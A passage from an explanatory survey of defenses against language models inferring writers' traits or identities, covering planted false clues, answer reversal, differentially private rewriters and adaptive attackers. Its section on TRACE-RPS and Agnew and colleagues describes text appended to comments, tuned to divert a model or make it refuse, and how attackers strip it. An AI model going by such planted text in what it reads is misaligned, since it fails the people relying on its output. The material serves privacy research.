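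The researchers tested this on 525 synthetic conversations covering the same eight traits as the Reddit profiles in *Beyond Memorization*. The attacker was Microsoft's Phi-3-small. Its accuracy fell from 71.2% to 7.2%, compared with 43.2% when the same model ran adversarial anonymization. Most of the improvement came from the false value. Ending the loop at the first wrong guess lowered accuracy only to 36.0%, and adding a false value lowered it to 9.5%. On 196 real Reddit posts, IncogniText reduced accuracy from 73.0% to 12.8%.

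The 7.2% somewhat overstates the defense's effectiveness, because Phi-3-small also did the rewriting, so the loop could continue until the attacker's own model got the answer wrong. When three other models did the rewriting, Phi-3-small was right between 13.5% and 15.4% of the time, which is still very low. Another weakness of the stopping rule is that the loop leaves the text unchanged if the user's model guesses wrong at the start, and a stronger attacker may find the trait there.

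IncogniText can also run on a small model. After Frikha and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 on Phi-3-small's rewrites, the attacker's accuracy on the Qwen2 model's output fell from 40.8% to 18.1%.

The rewrites scored 92.2 out of 100 for utility, compared with 98.8 for adversarial anonymization. The language model that scored them took points off for the false clues, which it counted as invented information. Frikha and colleagues reply that the writer wants the false clues included.

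### Whether a wrong answer counts as privacy

Paudel, Mandal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sanitization or Deception?* that a rewrite protects privacy only when it lowers both the attacker's accuracy and its confidence. If a man wants to hide his sex and a rewriter swaps a male emoji for a female one, the attacker confidently takes him for a woman. They call this deception. In another of their examples, a new parent mentions a first baby, which suggests an age of 25 to 30. Removing the word "first" and the mention of the baby widens the plausible range. Adding a mention of mid-term exams makes the parent look like a student of about 21, and an advertiser or a health service might act on that wrong age.

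To test the difference, they again used synthetic Reddit conversations and had three models rewrite them under two sets of instructions. One was to generalize details and invent nothing, and the other was to plant subtle cues to a different value of the attribute. Llama 3.3 70B then guessed each writer's sex, age, income or relationship status and rated its confidence from 0 to 1.

The subject of a conversation already suggests some traits, so the researchers compared each result with how confidently the model would guess from the topic alone:

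leakage = log₂(accuracy / confidence from the topic alone)

confidence boost = log₂(stated confidence / confidence from the topic alone)

They averaged both scores over topics. A leakage of 0 means that the text added nothing to the topic, and a fall of 1 means that accuracy halved. Converting their scores for GPT-4.1's rewrites back into percentages gives these rough estimates:

| Trait | Accuracy before | Accuracy, clues removed | Accuracy, false clues planted | Change in confidence, clues removed | Change in confidence, false clues planted |
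|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 89% | 56% | 19% | −16% | −4% |
| Relationship status | 74% | 51% | 14% | −8% | +1% |
| Income | 57% | 43% | 20% | −6% | +2% |
| Age | 67% | 53% | 41% | −6% | 0% |

False clues lowered the attacker's accuracy much more than removing clues did, and left its confidence about the same. Paudel and colleagues also report that deception often raised confidence, but their evidence doesn't support this. They tested for a decrease and treated the failure to find one as a significant increase. Confidence did stay high, though, which is all their argument requires.

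The two kinds of rewrite differ less than the argument suggests. Removing clues cut accuracy at inferring sex by more than a third but confidence by only a sixth, so the attacker must have made quite a few confident mistakes about texts that contained no deliberate falsehood. The confidence scores are also the model's own reports, and Paudel and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are hard to trust.

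They also put the whole loop into a single prompt that anyone with a chatbot can use. It instructs the model to rewrite the text, try to guess the trait from the rewrite, and revise until it can no longer guess it. This protected writers about as well as adversarial anonymization and used about a fifth as many tokens (the word fragments companies bill for when people use their models).

### Reversing the attacker's answers

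Deception has a more basic weakness than the harm a wrong label may do, as Duong and colleagues' test with swapped pronouns showed. Suppose that a trait has two equally common values and that an attacker guesses it correctly 85% of the time. A rewriter plants false clues and pushes the attacker down to 15%. If the attacker learns about the rewriter, it can reverse every answer and be right 85% of the time again, so the writers have gained nothing. If the rewriter had pushed accuracy to 50%, reversing the answers would also give 50%. For an attacker with accuracy a, the better of the two options gives

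max(a, 1 − a)

which is lowest at a = 50%.

By this measure, GPT-4.1 protected the writers' sex better when it removed clues than when it planted false ones. An attacker can turn the estimated 19% accuracy on text with false clues into 81% by reversing the answers, but can't improve on the 56% accuracy on text with clues removed. IncogniText's reported results look worse still. Frikha and colleagues write that it cut accuracy by at least 90% for every trait except income, where the cut was 86%. Accuracy on sex must therefore have been 10% or lower, and an attacker who reversed the model's answers would have been right at least 90% of the time.

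A model that is worse at planting false clues can do better on this test. When Paudel and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 32B to plant them, it often failed, and the attacker guessed sex correctly about 47% of the time. Reversing those guesses would raise the accuracy only to about 53%.

But the attacker needs a way to tell which answers to reverse. Suppose that one writer in ten uses the deceptive rewriter and the attacker can't tell which ones. Its original answers are right for 78% of all writers (0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 15%), and reversing all of them would lower this to 22%. The attacker will therefore keep its original answers, even though they are wrong for most of the people who use the rewriter. Reversing becomes the better strategy once more than half of all writers use it. False clues therefore work best when the attacker doesn't suspect that a writer is using them.

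Randomizing the planted value removes this dependence on secrecy. Suppose that the rewriter plants the true value with probability q and the false one otherwise, and that the attacker reads the planted value correctly 85% of the time. Its accuracy is then

0.85q + 0.15(1 − q)

| Chance that the planted value is true (q) | Attacker's accuracy | Accuracy after reversing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 85% |
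| 1/4 | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 50% |

If a fair coin decides whether the planted clues point to the writer's true trait or a false one, the attacker learns nothing about the trait from those clues, even knowing exactly how the rewriter works. But half of the writers then publish a text that points to their true trait. They are protected only because the attacker can't tell them from the other half, and a writer who tosses the coin again after an unwelcome result undoes that protection.

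The rewriter must also edit the text in the same way whichever value the coin picks. If it picks the true value, the rewriter still has to remove the original clues and plant new ones, or the unedited text will expose the writer. IncogniText as published would need a different stopping rule to do this, because it keeps rewriting as long as its own model infers the true value. Clues that survive the rewriting, such as the subject of the text, are a problem in either case.

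When a trait has more than two possible values, an informed attacker can rule out only one of them from a single false clue, but can rule out more from several. In Frikha and colleagues' experiments the planted value was always false, and they warn that someone who sees many rewritten texts by the same person could infer the true value from its absence. If a trait has four values and a program picks a false one at random for each post, there is a 95% chance that all three false values will have appeared after ten posts, leaving only the true one. Picking from all four values, including the true one, would prevent this, and Frikha and colleagues suggest this remedy but leave it for future work.

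### Making the model decline to answer

If the inferring model refuses to answer, the attacker has no answer to reverse. In an early attempt to block inference, *Data Defenses Against Large Language Models*, Agnew, Jiang and colleagues (2024) inserted a short passage into a text to divert the model to a harmless task, such as analyzing the text's theme. On 75 synthetic Reddit profiles, GPT-4o almost never inferred the personal trait from the protected versions, though it had succeeded on only about 40% of the originals.

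A more recent system, TRACE-RPS, combines rewriting with text that provokes a refusal. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, presented it at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. TRACE, the rewriting half, is a variant of adversarial anonymization that gives the editing model two extra kinds of help:

- **Revealing words.** Language models assign weights, called attention, to the words they draw on when producing the next one. TRACE asks a small Llama model about a trait and lists the 10 or 30 words in the comment with the highest weights.
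- **An inference chain.** A larger model writes out, step by step, how it got from the comment to its guess, and quotes the words behind each step.

The editing model then changes the listed words and tries to break the chain. With GPT-3.5 as both editor and attacker, the attacker's accuracy was 26.9%. Removing either the word list or the chain raised it to about 31.5%, and removing both raised it to 37.1%. These aids seem to matter less with a better editor. With GPT-4o in both roles, the attacker's accuracy on the same comments was 26.7% under TRACE and 25.7% under ordinary adversarial anonymization. But TRACE did clearly better on SynthPAI, where the attacker's accuracy was 33.9%, compared with 41.9% under ordinary adversarial anonymization.

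TRACE's instructions forbid inventing details, as Paudel and colleagues would want, but one of its rewrites still misled the attacker. The original writer, a James Bond fan, called himself "a bloke in Montreal". The rewrite changed this to "a person in a city" and replaced mentions of the films, books and gadgets with vague talk of stories and possibilities. The attacker's guess about the writer then changed from a man to a woman, citing "relatable and expressive" language.

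RPS, the blocking half, adds a short piece of text to the unchanged comment. An automated search tries many variations of this text and keeps those that make the model more likely to begin its reply with a refusal. The search requires the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, so Yan and colleagues used it only on open-weight models. The table shows how often each attacker inferred the right trait from synthetic comments, with GPT-4o as TRACE's editor.

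| Attacker's model | No defense | Agnew and colleagues' method | TRACE | RPS | TRACE and RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7% | 48.0% | 20.2% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.2% | 52.8% | 21.3% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1% | 49.7% | 18.5% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 7B | 49.7% | 47.1% | 18.1% | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 65.0% | 26.7% | no result | no result |
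| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 63.2% | 23.8% | no result | no result |

The older method did far worse here than in its developers' own tests. They had generated new passages for each text until one worked, which may explain part of the difference.

An accuracy of 0% also overstates the protection, because an attacker who gets a refusal can still guess. Yan and colleagues therefore calculated a second score that counts each refusal as a random guess, which raises the 0% for Llama 3.1 to 13.5%. The correction matters most for traits with few possible values, such as sex. With Llama 2 13B as the attacker, TRACE reduced accuracy on sex from 79% to 53%, and RPS reduced it to 0%. But an attacker who guesses at random after every refusal will be right about half the time, so the two methods hid writers' sex about equally well.

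Few writers know which model an attacker will use, so the added text needs to work on models other than the one it was tuned on. Text tuned on Llama 2 7B also lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, and Yan and colleagues report similar results for text tuned on the distilled DeepSeek model. They then tuned one piece of text on three Llama models together and tested it on two smaller ones that weren't used in the tuning. Accuracy fell from 33.1% to 6.9% on one and from 54.1% to 0% on the other. These results are encouraging for one family of small models, but they provide little evidence about GPT-4o or Gemini, let alone the strongest models of 2026.

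Even a small model may guess after refusing, as Qwen2.5 7B tended to do. For such models, Yan and colleagues instead tuned the added text to produce a particular wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman. This lowered Qwen's accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%, but it brings back the problem of reversal.

An attacker can also remove the added text. When Yan and colleagues cut off the last few characters of each comment, Llama 2 7B's accuracy recovered from 1.7% to 27.4%, although Llama 3.1's rose only to 0.8%. When they instead had GPT-4o remove anything odd from the comments first, Llama 2 7B reached 23.6% and Llama 3.1 reached 33.9%. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes a filter that strips planted instructions from a text before a model reads it and reduces their success to near zero on several benchmarks.

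Such failures are costly for anyone who relies on the added text alone, because the comment underneath still contains every clue. Combining it with TRACE at least leaves the attacker with an anonymized comment. And a person who simply reads the post isn't blocked at all. The search doesn't require the added text to make sense, so human readers would probably notice it and might conclude that the writer has something to hide. (A related defense in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) inserts text to mislead an embedding model, which attackers can use to match texts by the same person.)

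### False clues and honest readers

Planted clues mislead people as well as models. Anyone who reads that the nurse's daughter is sitting her A-levels will believe that the family lives in or near England. The argument that pseudonymous writers owe strangers no demographic data is a good defense of leaving the data out but a weaker one of making it up, since the nurse could have written "exams" without lying.

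Whether a false detail does harm depends largely on whether readers rely on it. Changing where the nurse lives makes no difference in a thread about tiredness, but in a thread about pay in Scottish hospitals it would make an otherwise honest account unreliable as evidence. Changing a reviewer's age or sex would likewise mislead readers if it affected how well the product suited the reviewer.

False clues can also hurt the writer. Paudel and colleagues worry about employment screening and other decisions based on inferred traits, where a confident error may do as much harm as a correct guess. People on a health forum might base their advice on an age the rewriter made up. Whistleblowers are at particular risk, because an employer who can show that one detail is false has a reason to dismiss the rest of the account.

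Agnew and colleagues defend deliberate interference with language models as a form of resistance. They argue that people may obstruct a system they never agreed to if they face a much more powerful party and mean only to protect themselves. They concede that people with "reprehensible views" can use the same tactics. Their case is strongest for text that blocks a model without telling readers anything untrue, but blocking can also hurt innocent readers. In their tests, the inserted passages cut GPT-4o's accuracy at answering questions about news articles from 80% to below 20% in many conditions, so a blind reader who asks a chatbot to summarize a protected post might get nothing useful.

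The reply about pseudonymous writers also leaves out the risk to third parties. If a rewriter changes the nurse's teenager to a toddler, a ward manager with a list of thirty names may suspect a colleague who really has a toddler.

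## Rewriting with a mathematical guarantee

Choosing which trait to plant by coin toss protects the writer even from an attacker who knows exactly how the rewriter works. Differential privacy applies the same idea to whole texts. The rewriter makes random changes, and a number called epsilon (ε) limits how much anyone can learn from the result. The limit holds even against adaptive attackers and models that nobody has built yet. No benchmark can show this for a heuristic anonymizer. But rewriters with a low ε have so far produced gibberish or false statements, and those that produce readable text have an ε so high that it guarantees almost no privacy.

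### What epsilon limits

In the local version of differential privacy, writers randomize their text before anyone else sees it. A rewriter M satisfies it if, for any two texts x and x′ and every possible output z,

Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = z]

No original may be more than e^ε times as likely as another to produce a given output. If ε is 0, every original is equally likely to produce that output, so the output reveals nothing about the original.

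Suppose a rewriter plants clues to a writer's true sex a quarter of the time and to the opposite sex the rest of the time. The planted clues then point to a woman for three quarters of men and a quarter of women. The ratio of these two shares is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

An attacker who initially considers two originals equally likely can pick the right one with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

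| ε | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

The same ceiling applies to guessing a trait with two equally common values. If the inequality holds for every pair of texts, it also holds when the output probabilities are averaged over texts by men and compared with the average over texts by women.

Further processing of the output can't weaken the guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the original text. A second model can therefore clean up a garbled rewrite without reducing privacy. *Just Rewrite It Again* uses this property to make private rewrites more useful.

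The requirement covers any two texts, however different. A rewritten comment about night shifts must be hard to distinguish from a rewritten soup recipe, which is much more protection than most writers need. *Just Rewrite It Again* points out that this strictness often forces a rewriter to add more noise.

### From noisy words to private paraphrases

Early methods changed one word at a time. MADLIB, from 2020, finds a word's position in a word embedding, moves it by a random amount and replaces the word with whichever one is nearest to the new position. It offers a weaker guarantee than standard differential privacy, called metric differential privacy, which multiplies ε by the distance between two possible original words. Someone who sees the output may therefore find it hard to tell whether the original word was "cocktail" or "drink", but easy to tell whether it was "cocktail" or "ferry".

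In one restaurant review, MADLIB changed "thoroughly enjoyed my $8 (normally $12) cocktail" to "thoroughly celebrated my $9) normally $14) cocktail". The changes damage the grammar but leave the subject obvious. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) shows that language models can use the remaining context to infer the original meaning, which sometimes weakens the protection. It also recommends running the same kind of reconstruction before releasing the text, to improve both its quality and its privacy.

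Other systems, such as ADePT and DP-BART, turn a whole sentence into a list of numbers, add noise to the numbers and generate a new sentence from them. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the software meets the assumptions of the proof. In *DP-Rewrite*, Igamberdiev, Arnold and Habernal (2022) found a privacy leak in the way ADePT's developers had pre-trained it.

*Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) introduced DP-Prompt, a simpler method that uses the randomness language models already have.

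1. The user gives a language model the text and asks for a paraphrase. The model assigns a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary.
2. The program clips the logits, so that all of them lie within a fixed range of width b.
3. It divides each logit u by a temperature T and gives the token a probability proportional to exp(u/T). A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal.
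4. It draws a token at random, adds it to the paraphrase and returns to the model for the next one, until the paraphrase has n tokens.

*DP-MLM* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of sampling to a model that fills in blanks. The program blanks out one word at a time and draws a replacement that fits the words on both sides. It also gives the model the original sentence, which keeps the result closer in meaning. "The cat sat on the mat" became "The kitten slept on the pillow" when the model was given the original sentence, and "A boy sat across the bench" when it was not.

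### How the budget grows with length

The bound for DP-Prompt follows from the clipping. Suppose that a token has the logit u when the model paraphrases one text and u′ when it paraphrases another. The ratio of the token's two probabilities is

exp((u − u′)/T) × [Σ exp(u′ⱼ/T) / Σ exp(uⱼ/T)]

where each sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Clipped logits differ by at most b, so the first factor is at most exp(b/T). The second factor has the same limit, because each term in the upper sum is at most exp(b/T) times the matching term in the lower one. One token therefore uses up to 2b/T of the privacy budget. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their costs add up, and a paraphrase of n tokens has

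ε = 2nb/T

This is the bound in Utpala and colleagues' main theorem. (An appendix restates the theorem without the 2, but the proof there restores it.)

With b = 10, T = 1 and n = 50, which is two or three sentences, ε is 1,000. An output may then be up to e^1000 times as likely to come from one text as from another, and e^1000 has 435 digits. Since an ε of 10 allows an attacker to be right 99.995% of the time, an ε of 1,000 does not rule out near-certain identification. The actual leakage may be far smaller, because the calculation assumes the worst possible pair of texts at every token, but the guarantee gives the writer no reason to expect that.

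Raising the temperature to 1,000 would lower ε to 1, but it would also shrink the largest possible gap between two logits from 10 to 0.01. The most probable token would then be only 1% more likely than the least probable, so the 50 tokens of the paraphrase would be almost random.

No temperature in between solves the problem. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the most favorable case, in which the right token has the highest possible logit and all the others have the lowest. The right token's probability is then

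e^(b/T) / (e^(b/T) + 49,999)

With b/T = 10, this probability is only 31%, so even the rewriter with an ε of 1,000 would usually choose a different token. Raising the probability to 90% requires a b/T of about 13, which means an ε of 26 per token and about 1,300 for the whole paraphrase.

Even these bounds hold only under conditions that ordinary software may not meet. Many programs sample only from the 40 or so most likely tokens, so a token can be possible for one original and impossible for another, in which case no finite ε holds. Utpala and colleagues tested DP-Prompt on ChatGPT, whose logits OpenAI did not let users see or clip at the time. They argue that the guarantee still holds because logits are always finite in practice, but a user who doesn't know b can't calculate ε.

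DP-MLM has a different gap because its developers' implementation doesn't replace stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of"). Two originals with different stopwords can therefore never produce the same output, so the guarantee for the whole text fails. Stopwords are mostly function words, which stylometry relies on heavily.

### What private rewrites look like

Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, ran one short product review through six private rewriters. The review begins "I've only used it once and it helped!" and later asks, in capitals, that nobody share the writer's name or email address. The table shows how three of the rewriters changed the opening.

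| Rewriter | ε = 1,000 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| DP-Prompt | unchanged | "Imagesated was 70 contacts too People distinguish maximize" |
| DP-MLM | "I ve only considered it once and it acted!" | "Fascinated enges only surprised it once and it ant!" |
| DP-ST | "I have used it." | "I am being used by Asos." |

For DP-Prompt and DP-MLM, these values are per token, so the bounds for the whole review are many times higher. At an ε of 1,000, DP-Prompt changed only the capital letters in the review. DP-ST replaces short statements extracted from the text with statements from a public collection, then has a language model turn them into sentences. This keeps the output grammatical at a low ε, but the output is no longer true.

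Li and colleagues then measured how much each rewriter revealed about the original text in practice. They showed an attacker a rewritten text and two possible originals, and asked which was the source. They calculated an empirical ε from the attacker's success rate p over 10,000 trials, using essentially ln(p / (1 − p)) with a margin for chance. A success rate of 90% gives an ε of about 2.2, and the highest ε the test could measure was 7.5.

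Systems with the same official ε had very different leakage scores. ADePT and DP-BART stayed near zero even with an official ε of 1,000 or more, while DP-Prompt and DP-MLM leaked much more as their ε rose. This is partly because ε applies to a whole sentence in ADePT and DP-BART but to a single token in DP-Prompt and DP-MLM. A user who compares two systems by their official ε may therefore choose the less private one.

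A low empirical ε can also mean that the rewriter is broken. When the researchers compared ADePT's and DP-BART's internal numbers before and after adding noise, they could match them almost perfectly, so the noise had hidden very little. Most of the protection came from the last step, in which the systems failed to turn the numbers back into anything like the original sentence. DP-Paraphrase, an earlier system based on GPT-2, leaked about the same amount at every setting because its output never had much to do with the input.

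Utpala and colleagues show ChatGPT's output degrading more gradually as the temperature rises. They had the model paraphrase a complaint about a garage that botched an oil change and recommended $1,300 to $1,400 of needless repairs. At a temperature of 1.5, the paraphrase was fluent and accurate. At 1.75, it wrongly stated that the customer had planned to spend the money. At 2.0, it included the phrase "my oil change was nowhere caplow and overall tidy professionalism".

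### Tests on known authors

ChatGPT's paraphrases at a temperature of 1.5 gave some protection in practice, even without a usable ε. Utpala and colleagues tested them on IMDb film reviews and Yelp business reviews, with ten candidate authors each. On the original reviews, the attacker's F1 score was 0.99 for IMDb and 0.97 for Yelp. Paraphrasing lowered these scores to about 0.45 and 0.25 for a static attacker, but only to about 0.89 and 0.74 for an adaptive attacker trained on ChatGPT's paraphrases. A classifier could tell positive reviews from negative ones as well after paraphrasing as before.

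With models that a writer could run at home, protection reduced the text's usefulness more. When the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 with clipped logits rewrote IMDb reviews at a temperature of 1.75, the adaptive attacker's score fell to 0.11, about the level of random guessing. The score for telling positive reviews from negative ones also fell to about chance, at 0.51.

In the DP-MLM paper, Meisenbacher and colleagues compared three private rewriters on reviews by ten Yelp authors. The attacker's F1 score on the original reviews was 87%. Each cell gives the static attacker's score, then the adaptive attacker's.

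| Rewriter | ε = 10 per token | ε = 50 per token | ε = 250 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-MLM | 14%, 62% | 47%, 74% | 51%, 74% |
| DP-Paraphrase | 12%, 20% | 12%, 22% | 13%, 26% |
| DP-Prompt | 10%, 19% | 25%, 25% | 62%, 57% |

At the lowest setting, DP-MLM protected almost perfectly against the static attacker, but the adaptive attacker scored more than four times as high, probably because DP-MLM keeps the stopwords and the word order. The other two methods did better at that setting by discarding most of the content. With all three, a classifier trained on the rewritten reviews was no better at recognizing sentiment than one that always answers "positive".

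### Sharing out a fixed budget

These rewriters give every token they replace the same ε. In a study from May 2026, Meisenbacher and colleagues instead set a total ε for each review and tested whether it matters how the rewriter divides that total among the words. A word with a larger share gets less noise and is more likely to stay unchanged.

They tried five ways of splitting a review into chunks, so that a phrase such as "all over the world" could count as one unit. They combined these with six ways of dividing the budget, from an even split to methods that estimate each word's importance. With two collections of reviews and three budgets, this made 180 combinations. All used MADLIB's noise, so their ε values aren't comparable with DP-Prompt's.

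The next table gives F1 scores for ten Yelp authors, averaged over the five ways of cutting up the text. It compares the even split with YAKE, a program for finding keywords. The last column shows how well a classifier recognized positive and negative reviews.

| Total ε | Sharing method | Static attacker | Adaptive attacker | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | none | 94.4% | 94.4% | 87.8% |
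| 18.7 | even split | 14.6% | 77.5% | 48.1% |
| 18.7 | YAKE | 57.5% | 88.7% | 67.8% |
| 187 | even split | 30.8% | 81.4% | 49.7% |
| 187 | YAKE | 73.4% | 89.2% | 79.5% |
| 935 | even split | 72.8% | 88.8% | 84.4% |
| 935 | YAKE | 87.0% | 91.4% | 86.0% |

With the smallest budget and an even split, the classifier could no longer recognize a review's sentiment, but the adaptive attacker still usually identified the author. The noise at this setting makes most content words nearly random, so the attacker was probably using what the program leaves unchanged, including punctuation and most stopwords.

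On reviews from Trustpilot, another review site, the attacker guessed the writer's sex instead, scoring 72.1% on the originals. With the smallest budget and an even split, the static attacker's score fell to 44.2% and the adaptive attacker's to 56.7%, while the sentiment score fell from 98.2% to 77.9%.

One Trustpilot review shows why YAKE protects so little. Splitting the budget evenly turned "Great website, products and customer service!" into "anthemic help create, and products or services!" YAKE also garbled the opening, but it kept a long passage about not having to "sit on hold or go through a complicated automated system" word for word, apparently because it had given nearly all the budget to a few parts of the review.

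Both the chunks and the sharing method made a statistically significant difference to the study's trade-off score, which weighs privacy gained against utility lost. But the score can rise while privacy gets worse. For the even split on Yelp, it rose from 0.128 at the smallest budget to 0.289 at the largest, although the adaptive attacker became more accurate. Meisenbacher and colleagues point this out and suspect that utility counts for too much in such scores.

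### A more impersonal voice

Differentially private rewriting also changes a text's style. In *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style*, Arnold (2026) ran 9,691 web documents, from personal blogs to legal terms, through DP-Paraphrase and DP-MLM, with ε between 10 and 250. Arnold then counted how often 67 grammatical features appeared in the originals and the rewrites.

Both programs cut personal pronouns, direct questions and words that place an event in time or space. DP-Paraphrase also used fewer clauses with "because" or "although", but its use of words such as "since" and "whereas" rose to nearly 2.5 times the human rate. By contrast, DP-MLM favored "because". Overall, the rewrites read less like someone talking to a reader and more like an impersonal report. The rewrites, especially DP-Paraphrase's, were also less openly persuasive. The nurse's comment would probably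 lose "I", "my youngest" and "again", and with them much of its exasperation.

As ε rose, the style of DP-MLM's rewrites moved back toward that of the original texts, but the style of DP-Paraphrase's rewrites did not. Arnold attributes this to the sentences DP-Paraphrase was trained to paraphrase. So part of the change in style comes from the model's training and gives the writer no formal privacy.

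Arnold's study measures style, not content, although Arnold writes that both programs preserve content. Other tests suggest that DP-Paraphrase does not. In the DP-MLM paper's Yelp test, DP-Paraphrase's output had a similarity of only about 0.35 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Some of the change in style may therefore come from the change in content.

A uniform, impersonal voice might make authors harder to tell apart, but Arnold did not test this.

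### The limit that binds every method

Ren and colleagues note that keeping a text useful often means keeping its meaning, which may leave privacy at risk. A short proof shows that this tradeoff limits every rewriter, whether or not it uses differential privacy.

Let A be the writer's trait, Y the rewritten text and C the content that the writer wants to get across. The mutual information I(A;Y) measures, in bits, how much reading Y reduces uncertainty about A on average. I(A;Y|C) measures the same thing for a reader who already knows C. There are two ways to add up what Y and C together reveal about A, and they must give the same total:

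I(A;Y) + I(A;C|Y) = I(A;C) + I(A;Y|C)

If a reader can recover C from Y, then learning C after reading Y adds nothing, so I(A;C|Y) = 0. The last term can't be negative. Therefore

I(A;Y) = I(A;C) + I(A;Y|C) ≥ I(A;C)

The rewritten text reveals at least as much about the trait as its content does, because an attacker can always work out the content and ignore everything else.

Consider a driver who wants to complain about Melbourne's hook turn, which requires drivers to turn right from the left lane. Suppose that one in eight people on the forum lives in Melbourne, and that 10% of them complain about this rule, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. A reader who knows only that a comment makes this complaint can be 93% sure that its writer lives in Melbourne:

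(1/8 × 0.1) / (1/8 × 0.1 + 7/8 × 0.001) = 0.93

A rewriter can remove the city's name, the driver's spelling and every trace of Australian English, but this clue remains as long as the complaint is understandable. A vaguer comment, such as that some local traffic rules confuse visitors, would reveal less about the city but would change the driver's point.

The same reasoning explains why a low ε for a whole text can't work, however good the model. Suppose that a text makes one of a million possible points and that readers identify the right one 99% of the time. For any text making a different point, readers make a mistake only 1% of the time, and those mistakes are spread over 999,999 wrong answers. At least one of these answers must therefore be at least 99 × 999,999 times as likely when it is the true point as when it is a mistake. This requires an ε of at least

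ln(99 × 999,999) ≈ 18.4

Even a perfect rewriter would need an ε far above the values that give meaningful protection, simply because its readers can understand it.

The proof does not determine how small I(A;Y|C) can be. This term covers style and incidental detail. In a thread about tiredness, the nurse is saying that night shifts are exhausting, which people in many places could say. A rewriter may remove the ferry, the exam, the dialect and the three dots, which are all style or incidental detail.

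In principle, a rewriter can bring this term to zero. The writer could reduce the comment to a bare statement of its point, and a model that never sees the original could write a new comment from that statement. If the statement contains only C, the new comment depends on the writer only through C. But differential privacy doesn't determine what the point is, so the writer has to decide that and keep personal phrasing out of the statement. Someone who posts repeatedly also reveals a new C each time.

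## Attackers that adapt or grow stronger

When a rewriter has no mathematical guarantee, researchers can test it only against the attackers they have. The most informative tests keep the rewriting fixed and change the attacker, by either retraining it on rewritten text or replacing it with another model.

### Retraining on rewritten text

For *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, researchers trained a random forest on 80 posts by each of 15 bloggers and tested it on another 20 from each. They disguised the posts with Mutant-X and with DS-PAN, a rule-based program that expands or contracts phrases such as "I'm", cuts remarks in parentheses and replaces words with synonyms.

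The team then simulated an adaptive attacker by running the same two programs on the bloggers' known posts and training new classifiers on the output. The table shows how often each classifier identified the right blogger. A random guess would be right 6.7% of the time.

| Classifier trained on | Original posts | Posts after DS-PAN | Posts after Mutant-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 76.7% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
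| DS-PAN's output | 57.3% | 68.6% | 57.3% |
| Mutant-X's output | 72.0% | 48.5% | 75.7% |
| Both programs' output | 68.3% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Originals and both programs' output | 66.3% | 61.2% | 68.8% |

Mutant-X lowered the classifier's accuracy by 32.4 percentage points, but retraining on Mutant-X's output restored 31.4 of them. The attacker needed only a copy of the program for this, not a better classifier. Mutant-X leaves articles, prepositions and punctuation almost unchanged, so a retrained classifier can presumably learn to rely on those instead of the words the program changes.

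DS-PAN kept more of its effect. Retraining restored 17.9 of the 26 points it had removed. The team attributes this to DS-PAN's more frequent and more drastic changes, which also preserved less of the original meaning. DS-PAN's average METEOR score was 0.38, compared with 0.46 for Mutant-X.

An attacker who doesn't know which program the writer used can train a classifier on the output of both and lose only a few percentage points of accuracy. Training on the wrong program's output alone is riskier. A classifier trained on Mutant-X's output identified the writers of 48.5% of the texts disguised with DS-PAN, slightly fewer than a classifier trained only on undisguised posts. The team concludes that training on obfuscated text tends to help even when the attacker guesses wrong, but they averaged this result with the result of the opposite mistake, training on DS-PAN's output when the writer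 used Mutant-X, which did help. A rewriter that the attacker has never seen may therefore continue to protect writers for a while.

The average also hides large differences between people. On DS-PAN's texts, all three kinds of classifier identified one blogger every time and another no more than 35% of the time. The rate for a third rose from 45% to 80% once the attacker had trained on DS-PAN's output. Each rate comes from only 20 posts, but even if a tool halves an attacker's accuracy on average, a writer can't assume it will do so for them.

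Retraining also restored much of the attacker's accuracy on ChatGPT's paraphrases and on the output of several differentially private rewriters, as the previous section described.

### Recognizing that a text has been rewritten

An attacker with several classifiers has to decide which one to use. The classifier trained on everything correctly attributed only 66.3% of the ordinary posts, about ten points fewer than the one trained on originals alone. If the attacker can tell which posts are disguised, it can send those to a retrained classifier and the rest to the one trained on originals. Sorting mistakes do little harm, since the classifier trained on both programs' output still correctly attributed 68.3% of the ordinary posts.

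Detection would help even more against planted false clues. An attacker who knows which texts contain them also knows which answers to reverse.

In *A Girl Has A Name*, Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020) tested whether software can detect text rewritten by DS-PAN, Mutant-X and a 2016 program that moves a text toward average style. Their method uses a language model, such as Google's BERT, to estimate how likely each word is in its context. People mostly choose words that fit, but a program that replaces "toolbox" with "wrench" leaves unlikely ones, and a classifier can learn to recognize the resulting pattern of probabilities.

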